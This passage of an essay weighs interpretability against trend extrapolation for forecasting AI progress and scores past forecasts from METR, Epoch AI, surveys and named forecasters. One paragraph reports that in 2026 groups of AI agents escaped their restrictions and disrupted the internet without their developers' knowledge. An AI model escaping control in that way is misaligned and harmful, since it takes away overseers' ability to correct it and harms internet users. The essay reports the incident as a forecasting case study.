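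This is the kind of risky numerical test that Meehl wanted psychologists to attempt, and the theory passed it. But the theory predicts an average over many tokens, not whether a model will be able to write a legal brief or whether it will lie in one. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own, and they hope that interpretability will fill the gap. However, interpretability has few general laws. The theory of neural networks is therefore well supported in places but far from complete.

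### Predicting one model's output on a given input

Knowledge of how a neural network works helps with some forecasts more than others. The easiest thing to forecast is what an existing model will do with a particular input, because anyone with the weights can run the model and see the result without understanding it. Researchers therefore test whether their descriptions of the model's parts can replace the parts themselves.

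Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model was 95 per cent accurate at telling random text from passages that made the neuron fire. When the researchers switched neurons off, the predictions of the model containing them got worse. Replacing the missing activations with ones simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. The result applies to strong activations in a single model.

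When an event is rare, a judge that is 95 per cent accurate can still be wrong about most of the cases it picks out. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right about 95 per cent of the passages where it does and 95 per cent of those where it doesn't. In a million passages, the judge would correctly pick out 950 and wrongly pick out about 50,000, so fewer than 2 per cent of its choices would be real cases.

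Comparisons with simpler methods give mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons that seemed to detect harmful text. These generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The classifier is an actuarial rule, so the old finding in favour of actuarial prediction holds here too, but the neurons have the advantage when nobody has labelled any examples. The neurons were also about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

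### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Running a model on known inputs does not show what it will do with inputs that nobody thought to try. Understanding how the model works ought to be most valuable for predicting those cases. Meehl's clinicians similarly hoped that understanding a patient would help them foresee how the patient would act in a new situation.

Li and colleagues built their 270 networks to test this. Each network took a string of up to 40 parentheses and output yes or no. In the training data, every string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, like (()), or had neither property, so a network could get every answer right by counting or by checking the nesting. The researchers then tried strings such as )(, which has equal numbers but is not properly nested. All the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on the familiar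 kind of string, but they split into groups on the new kind. Some counted, some checked the nesting, and a few checked only whether the first parenthesis was an opening one.

The researchers tried to predict a network's group using only its internal activity on familiar strings. They looked at attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input the network draws on. Some heads distinguished the points in a string where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones, which a check for nesting needs to do. Networks with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. A similar clue was also predictive for 79 small language models that turned statements into questions.

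But these heads often did not help a network follow the rule that their presence predicted. Disabling one type made the network worse at checking the nesting, as one would expect, but disabling the more common type made it better, so heads of that type had been interfering with the rule. The effects of disabling attention patterns also differed considerably between familiar and unfamiliar strings, with a correlation of only 0.24.

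The experiment looks more like a good actuarial study than a physicist's deduction. Knowledge of how the networks might work suggested which cue to look for, and a count over many networks showed that the cue predicted the outcome. Dawes recommended the same division of labour between doctors and equations. The method needs many comparable cases, though, and a forecaster worried about one large commercial model does not have 270 versions of it. Li and colleagues also expect the method to be harder to use on real-world tasks, where nobody knows in advance which rules a model might have learned.

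Causal understanding has had some success with larger models. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and others of how a language model handles a counting task. The researchers used the attention patterns to work out a specific way to make the model fail, and built what amounts to a visual illusion for it. A 2025 study by Jing Huang and others found that features that caused a model's behaviour on familiar inputs predicted its errors on unfamiliar ones better than non-causal features did. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless describes detecting such failures as a significant challenge for current methods. It is also harder to rule out other weaknesses than to find one.

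### Predicting the abilities of the next model

AI researchers have a great advantage over psychologists because they can inspect a model's weights, but a model that nobody has trained yet has no trained weights to inspect. To forecast what such a model will do, they have to rely on theory or on what they know about earlier models.

An early success came from the study of "grokking", in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), trained a small network to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. The network first learned the training sums by heart and failed on new ones. Much later, it quickly became accurate on those too. By taking the finished network apart, the researchers found that it treated numbers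 as angles and added them by rotation, with the help of identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

The researchers could then measure how far this method had developed at each point in training. It had been growing steadily well before the network's accuracy on new sums jumped. A sudden new ability can thus have a gradual cause, which someone with the right measure could detect in advance. However, the researchers devised their measure after they had worked out how the finished network did the task. To warn of a new ability in a larger model, they would have to know what mechanism to look for before any model had it.

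testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that a founding paper of the field, published in 2021, hoped that interpretability might even anticipate the safety problems of powerful models that did not exist yet. Five years later, the clearest advance predictions about larger models are of the best learning rate and of the loss. Both are useful to a developer, but neither is an ability. A modest improvement in loss might bring a new skill or none that anyone notices.

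Knowledge of today's models may still carry over to the next ones. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different designs and training data represent the world in similar ways, and that they become more alike as they improve. If this continues, a mechanism found in one model will probably also be present in its successor. Simon and colleagues add that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how it is measured.

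### Predicting effects on the world

Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, crime or medicine depend on much more than the model. Suppose researchers knew that next year's model could do 40 per cent of an accountant's tasks. To forecast accountants' employment, they would also need to know the model's price, how quickly firms will adopt it, what regulators will allow, and whether people will buy more accounting if it gets cheaper. The model's weights don't contain this information, so a forecaster who reasons from the mechanism has to make assumptions about each factor, just as a clinician has to guess whether a patient will lose his job.

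Recent events suggest that access to a model's internals is not enough to foresee what the model will do. According to *Media Monitor*, reports in the summer of 2026 revealed that groups of AI agents from leading companies had escaped their restrictions and disrupted the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge, even though the companies had all the models' weights. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers now investigate such incidents, often by working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. This work may prevent similar incidents, but it explains behaviour only after the event.

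### Will networks become predictable?

Simon and colleagues expect a predictive science of neural networks, mainly by analogy with physics. A litre of gas contains far too many molecules to follow, yet a short equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature. Large networks might likewise be simpler to describe as a whole than in detail. The smooth fall of the loss supports this view, as do the regularities shared by networks with very different designs. Experiments on networks are also easy to repeat and measure, so researchers can test a new idea in days.

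Many interpretability researchers have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to fully understand models' mechanisms, but Lindsey reports that over the past year it has switched to work that should help with safety within 18 months. These changes are only weak evidence that full understanding is out of reach, since the reasons Lindsey gives are mostly about urgency. For example, the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can rely less on reading it.

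The optimists and the doubters also want different things from a prediction. Suppose a model handles a billion requests a day and does something dangerous in one out of every ten million, or 100 times a day. A theory like the gas equation might predict the model's average performance very accurately but give no information about those 100 actions. That could satisfy someone who forecasts general progress, but not someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe.

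### Is there a broken leg for a capability trend?

A finding about how networks work would justify overriding a trend in AI capabilities, such as a steady rise in test scores, only if it were objective and nearly certain to change the outcome, as the professor's broken leg was.

Some findings come close to this for a single model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, none of the 90 one-layer networks learned the nesting rule, so anyone who knew that a network had one layer could safely have predicted that it would fail on the new strings, whatever its score on the old ones. In a more practical example, Shone and Dunlap examined methods for training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Developers who use these methods check that the model then fails a test on the subject, but most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A forecaster who knew this should not take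 the low score to mean that the danger has gone.

Neither finding would stop a capability trend, because the trend follows the best model at each date and developers who learn of a weakness try to build the next model without it. Adding a second layer, for example, was enough to make the nesting rule learnable. To count as a broken leg for the trend, an obstacle would have to hold back every developer at once and be too hard to work around.

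A theory of the loss curve might one day justify overriding a capability trend. Suppose the loss is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.10, so that ten times as much data cuts it by 21 per cent. If a well-tested theory showed that the only text still available would change the power to −0.05, the same increase would cut the loss by just 11 per cent. Forecasters would then have good reason to expect slower progress from adding data, though developers might find other ways to improve their models. The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues is a step towards such a theory, but it has been tested by them only on small models and predicts loss, not abilities. So far, no finding about the inner workings of neural networks justifies overriding a trend.

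## What would an actuarial rule for AI progress look like?

A forecaster needs to know how well a trend predicts before deciding what could override it. Most trend models of AI progress extrapolate a model's loss, an index of its test scores, or the length of the tasks it can complete. They are all mechanical, but they have been tested much less than the rules Meehl studied.

### Loss

A scaling law describes how loss falls as developers use more computing power for training. A common form is:

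loss = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation, L₀ is a floor that no model can get below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. If α is 0.15, a developer who quadruples its computation each year will cut the part of the loss above the floor by 19 per cent a year. If a chip shortage limits the increase to a doubling, the cut is only 10 per cent. Forecasting the loss on a particular date therefore requires a separate forecast of computation.

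### Test scores

Loss is not an ability, so forecasters also follow scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

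score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope, a, is higher for benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, and models one, two and three units above it score 73, 88 and 95 per cent. A rise from 88 to 95 per cent therefore counts as much as a rise from 50 to 73. Epoch fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes to all the scores at once, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.

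Epoch AI fits a straight line to the scores of models that set a new record when they came out. In September 2026 it reported that the record had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Among earlier kinds of model, the rate was 6 points a year. Extending the newer line to 1 January 2027 gives a score of about 170 for a record-setting model, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 166 to 176.

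### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the task's length for humans, t:

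p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 70 per cent chance on a 3-hour task and a 30 per cent chance on a 48-hour task. It reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of about 1.2 hours or less.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work by itself. It also hides a lot of variation between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

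METR plots the horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. Growth has been faster since 2023. As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figure for that period as 129 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158.

### From one hour to forty

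To grow from one hour to forty, a full working week, the horizon must double about 5.3 times (log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3). That would take 37 months at seven months per doubling, or 21 months at four. METR's estimate of 129 days per doubling gives 23 months, and the ends of its confidence interval give 18 and 28.

The starting point matters as well. This table shows when the horizon would reach 40 hours if the forecaster started from different models:

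| Starting model | Released | Horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | January 2028 | December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours | August 2027 | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | February 2027 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, at 80% success | February 2026 | 1.2 hours | January 2029 | October 2027 |

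The first three rows give different dates because the models don't lie exactly on the trend line. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every two and a half months, faster than either assumed rate. A line fitted to many models depends less on the latest one, but someone still has to choose where the line begins. In the last row, requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 delays the date by one to two years.

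If the true horizon is half the estimate, the forecast date is only one doubling time too early, however distant the target. An error in the doubling time adds up with every further doubling. It is therefore reassuring that *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under several ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizon estimates were less robust. A systematic error in the task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move a forecast by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

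The shape of the curve can matter even more than the rate. Suppose one forecaster assumes every doubling takes four months, and another assumes the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Starting from one hour, they predict horizons of 5.7 and 6.6 hours after ten months, a difference too small to detect. After 20 months they predict 32 and 96 hours. After 40 months the first predicts about 1,000 hours and the second predicts an infinite horizon.

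### One history instead of many cases

Burgess had records of 3,000 men, each of whom either kept or broke his parole, but AI progress has only one history. Epoch's line for reasoning models rests on 13 models released over 21 months by a few companies that build on their own and one another's earlier work. A chip shortage or a new training method could affect all of these companies.

Using only record-setting models makes the fit look better than it is, because each point has to be higher than the last. Thirteen random numbers between 0 and 100, sorted and plotted at equal intervals, will usually lie close to a straight line too.

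A true actuarial rule would need many separate histories. A statistician might collect technologies whose performance had doubled at a steady rate for several years, and count how many kept up that rate for the next three. The result would depend on whether AI belonged with computer chips, aircraft speeds or something else, which is the reference-class problem again. Forecasters who use the trend models avoid this choice by relying on AI's own past, but they then have to choose which part of that past to use. Extending Epoch's line for the older kinds of model to June 2026 would have given about 144 points, but the actual record was 162.

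### Choosing the measure

Sarbin's clerk knew in advance that the outcome would be first-quarter grades. People who forecast AI progress can choose among many outcomes, and often choose after seeing the data. In September 2026 Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points and the mathematics version with 170, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

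Even on a single measure, equal increases may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are almost as easy for AI as 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons may have come from models passing through this easier range, but that can't explain the growth from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, which took place entirely above it.

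### When benchmarks fill up

Trend models are least reliable at the frontier, where forecasters need them most. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and it later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered in 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

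With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the formula for the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimate fell despite the better performance because the original curve had to be shallow to fit a few failures on easy tasks, and a shallow curve crosses 50 per cent later. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to about 7 hours. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

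METR has since extended the test, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. New tasks keep the measure useful, but they also make it harder to tell whether a change in the trend comes from the models or the test.

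### Tests on withheld data

METR and Fithian both cross-validated their curves by withholding tasks rather than later models. This tests how well a curve measures existing models, but not whether the trend will continue.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closer to what a forecaster needs. Epoch fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to four measures of ability. It fitted them to the data up to a certain point, predicted the later results, then moved the point forward and repeated the test. For three of the four measures, the most accurate predictions over six months came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely.

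This is a real test, but it is easier than the one Sarbin's equation passed. Epoch chose its candidates in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had changed the rate of progress. Nobody in 2023 could have proposed a separate line for them. The test periods also overlap, so one surprising model can count for or against a curve several times. Success over six months is also weak evidence that a curve will forecast well three years ahead.

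### Do different series agree?

Defenders of trend models can reply that several series, built in different ways, show similar patterns, and that if one had a flaw, the others should reveal it. This reply has some merit, because Epoch found that its general index, METR's time horizon and a separate mathematics index all sped up around the time reasoning models appeared.

They differ more in how much they sped up. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in its index nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 to 15 points a year, while METR's horizon grew only 40 per cent faster from October 2024. The fourth series in Epoch's test, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on those conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from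 before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

The three series that agree are not very independent either. All three consist largely of programming and mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. Developers can train models directly on such problems, so progress there may be faster than elsewhere. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. But for its November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The agreement is therefore good evidence of faster progress on checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence about work that requires judgment.

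Different data series can also show different current rates of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that a METR study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this estimate. Epoch's index shows no such jump. Its trend line, fitted to models released up to June, projected 165.8 points for mid-September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic's own index rises differently from Epoch's because it contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more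 influence on Epoch's at the top end.

### A fair contest with experts

A fair contest between a trend model and experts would follow Grove and Meehl's conditions for comparing clinicians with rules, such as having both sides forecast the same outcomes. The modeller would choose the measure, starting date and curve in advance, and state what to do if scores reach the benchmark's maximum. Both sides would give probabilities, which the organisers could compare using the Brier score. If half of the experts saw the model's forecast and recorded their reasons for departing from it, the organisers could learn which departures improved the forecasts.

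A survey by the AI Digest came fairly close to this. According to Epoch AI, 421 people forecast scores on five benchmarks, AI companies' revenue and other outcomes for the end of 2025. Entering a trend model beforehand would have made the survey a contest. But the organisers updated some of the starting scores several weeks after the survey opened, so some people seem to have based their forecasts for one coding benchmark on a record of 55 per cent when the record was already 72. A fair contest would give everyone the same up-to-date figures.

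The organisers would also need many more questions. If experts really beat the model on 60 per cent of questions, the organisers would need about 200 independent questions for a good chance of distinguishing this from luck. Benchmark scores are far from independent, because the same few AI models set most of the records and a model that is good at one test tends to be good at others. The organisers would therefore need more than 200 questions, preferably spread over several years and including outcomes other than test scores.

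## How did AI forecasts made from 2012 to 2022 turn out?

Nobody held a full contest of that kind between 2012 and 2022, but many people recorded forecasts about AI, and some can now be scored. Most forecasters underestimated language models, especially in mathematics, while several overestimated robots, chip factories and AI in hospitals.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median answer was an even chance that machines would do most jobs as well as a typical person by some time between 2040 and 2050. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for this stricter standard was an even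 chance by 2061. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describes a 2019 survey in which the answer to a similar question was 2060.

None of these dates has arrived, but the answers were inconsistent enough to make them doubtful. In 2016 the researchers predicted that machines would be able to do all tasks in 45 years. A subset asked about all occupations, which is nearly the same thing, said 122 years. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to be able to do all tasks in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who took it in North America. Seniority and citations made no difference to the forecasts. Knowledge of AI seems unlikely to explain such large gaps.

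The date also moved abruptly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that it shifted by only one year between 2016 and 2022, to 2060, and then by 13 years in the next year, to 2047. The expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved by an average of one year in that last year.

Forecasts about those specific tasks are easier to score. Researchers in the 2016 survey had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing simple Python code. Levermore (2023) judged that they had expected about nine by February 2023 and that AI had reached ten, though he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. Their Brier score was 0.21, against 0.25 for saying 50 per cent every time. It would have been worse if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away (about 0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29).

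So the researchers got the overall pace about right. They also had some idea of which milestones would come first. AI had reached four of the eight milestones they had given at least an even chance, and six of the other 24. But someone who gave every milestone a 31 per cent chance, the share AI had reached, would also have scored 0.21.

AI could write Python code, transcribe speech and answer open-ended questions sooner than the forecasters expected. They had also expected it to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant and beat the best Angry Birds players by 2022, but it could not yet do either. Their largest error has since been in mathematics. They thought AI would match the best students in the Putnam competition, an American university contest, in about 2050, and would routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals in about 2059. But AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International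 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025, and were solving famous open problems by 2026.

### Benchmark scores

Trend extrapolation had a small early success in 2016. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage plotted the best scores of AI systems on a set of Atari games and predicted that the median score would reach 190 to 250 per cent of human level by the end of the year. Results in two DeepMind papers that autumn fell near the bottom and the top of his range. He then made a longer list of forecasts for 2017, many not based on any data series. He later called those "a mixed bag" and said he trusted his short-term forecasts less.

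The best-known miss was on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with free-form answers. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created MATH, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the record score on MATH and three other benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022) writes in *AI forecasting one year in* that such forecasters combine base rates, trends, reference classes and expert opinion.

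The best score on MATH was then 6.9 per cent. The forecasters predicted 12.7 per cent for June 2022, and the result was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, they predicted 57.1 per cent, and the result was about 68 per cent. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Models improved somewhat faster than the forecasters expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at resisting images designed to fool them.

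In 2021, Steinhardt thought the forecasters were too bold, writing that he was "still surprised that forecasters predicted 52% on MATH" by 2025. AI had almost reached that score by June 2022.

The forecast missed by so much partly because of luck. Google published the 50.3 per cent result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier the record was still about 7 per cent, and the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been slightly too high. Extrapolating from earlier scores would have done no better, because they had hardly changed. One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested a more useful outside view, based on how quickly scores rise on other benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, they rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year.

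Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a forecast without that limit. The score of 50.3 per cent was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt then made his own forecast for June 2023. He looked at the overall trend, but also listed particular sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how much each would add (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The record on MATH reached 69.6 per cent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the record on MMLU was at the 66th. He had identified most of the causes correctly, but forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data. He judged that Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, had done about as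 well as he had, and that Hypermind had done worst of the groups he compared that year.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reads too much into this experiment when it concludes that machine learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year. No researchers had registered forecasts for the first year, and Steinhardt based his low opinion of them on informal conversations.

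### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters and experts answered the same questions in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
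|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off each time. This differs from Tetlock's finding that experts forecast no better in their own fields than outside them. Part of the experts' advantage may have come from following AI news. Steinhardt points out that the superforecasters' first answers on MATH did not account for Google's result, which had come out only weeks before.

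The participants expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, so the participants did not underestimate technology in general.

The superforecasters and experts also underestimated growth in spending on AI training, which already had a trend. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with figures from Epoch AI, which put yearly growth at 34 to 91 per cent. The superforecasters expected 6 to 11 per cent and the experts 6 to 20. The superforecasters also estimated that spending at the time was $35 million. At 11 per cent a year, it would have taken about ten years to reach $100 million, a level that leading training runs passed in 2023.

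Across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. This is the period's closest equivalent to one of Meehl's comparisons, and as in most of those, human judgment did not beat a simple rule. But most of the questions were about subjects other than AI, such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. On the AI benchmarks, a rule that predicted no change would have done very badly.

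### Odds on the mathematical olympiad

In November 2021, the AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a question they disagreed on. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky wrote, "My probability is at least 16%." Christiano started below 4%, then read through ten years of olympiad problems and found them easier for a machine than he remembered. "Maybe I'll go 8%," he wrote.

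AI won gold at the IMO in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. He and Yudkowsky had both thought this unlikely, so neither made a good forecast, but Yudkowsky's was better. Christiano had written in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that "If Eliezer wins, he gets 1 bit of epistemic credit", which means that anyone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano added that readers could reasonably change their minds by less, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question.

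Christiano said at the time that there was "~no trend to extrapolate", because few people had worked on the problem, so this was not a defeat for trend extrapolation. Yudkowsky suspected that theorem-proving programs lacked one key idea. The winners in 2025 were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so his forecast may have been closer for reasons other than the ones he gave. Christiano had also given AI only a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem, and the 2025 models failed to solve it.

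### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report tried to estimate when AI that could transform the world would arrive. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then extrapolated how quickly the computation available to developers would grow, adjusting for improvements in algorithms. This method combined trends with a theory of what intelligence requires, and it gave an estimate in the 2050s.

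Cotra's forecast date for transformative AI can't be scored yet, but the assumptions behind it can. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that she was right that more computation would drive progress, and roughly right about spending and the price of chips. Her large error was about algorithms, which she assumed would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Later measurements suggest 200 per cent. As a result, effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she expected. If transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as developers had at the start, reaching it takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

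Cotra had taken her estimate mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68 per cent a year. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as image recognition, so she had extrapolated the wrong series. She then used her judgment to slow the trend further, arguing that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI, for which no benchmark exists. The argument was sensible, but the adjustment made her estimate less accurate, and even the unadjusted figure would have been far too low.

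Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that of the parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." But the model used single values for such quantities instead of ranges, and it gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. Some of Alexander's readers suspect that a higher figure for algorithms would have made little difference, because she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander doubts this, since Cotra had almost no other data on algorithms to choose from.

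### Kokotajlo's essay about 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the future. He discussed it in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He based the growth of models on trends, including Cotra's work. For the rest, he started with what language models could already do and asked, "What's the obvious next step once you've got this?" A model that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself before answering, and several such models can check one another's work.

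That sequence proved very accurate. For 2025 he wrote, "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore," and expected developers to focus on making models work longer before answering. For 2026 he wrote, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." He predicted training runs costing more than $100 million by 2023. He also predicted American restrictions on chips for China, which came two years earlier than in his story. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly by 2026, and more than a billion do.

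His predictions were less accurate outside the technology itself. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate systems for different political groups, which did not happen. New chip factories took longer than he thought, and the chip shortage got worse instead of easing. He also thought developers would train assistants on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research.

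Kokotajlo graded his own predictions, and he admits that some were too vague to judge and that he was lucky with the exact years. A story with dozens of details also gives a generous reader many chances to find a match. Still, it is hard to attribute his correct ordering of chatbots, step-by-step reasoning and agents to hindsight, because he wrote it down beforehand.

### Claims about what AI could or could not do

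Other people who reasoned from how AI works made forecasts that turned out badly. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists "within five years", though he said it might take ten. He reasoned that a program could learn from far more scans than any doctor sees.

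Programs did become very good at detecting particular diseases in scans. But Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and regulators, insurers and hospitals affect how quickly a program comes into use. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

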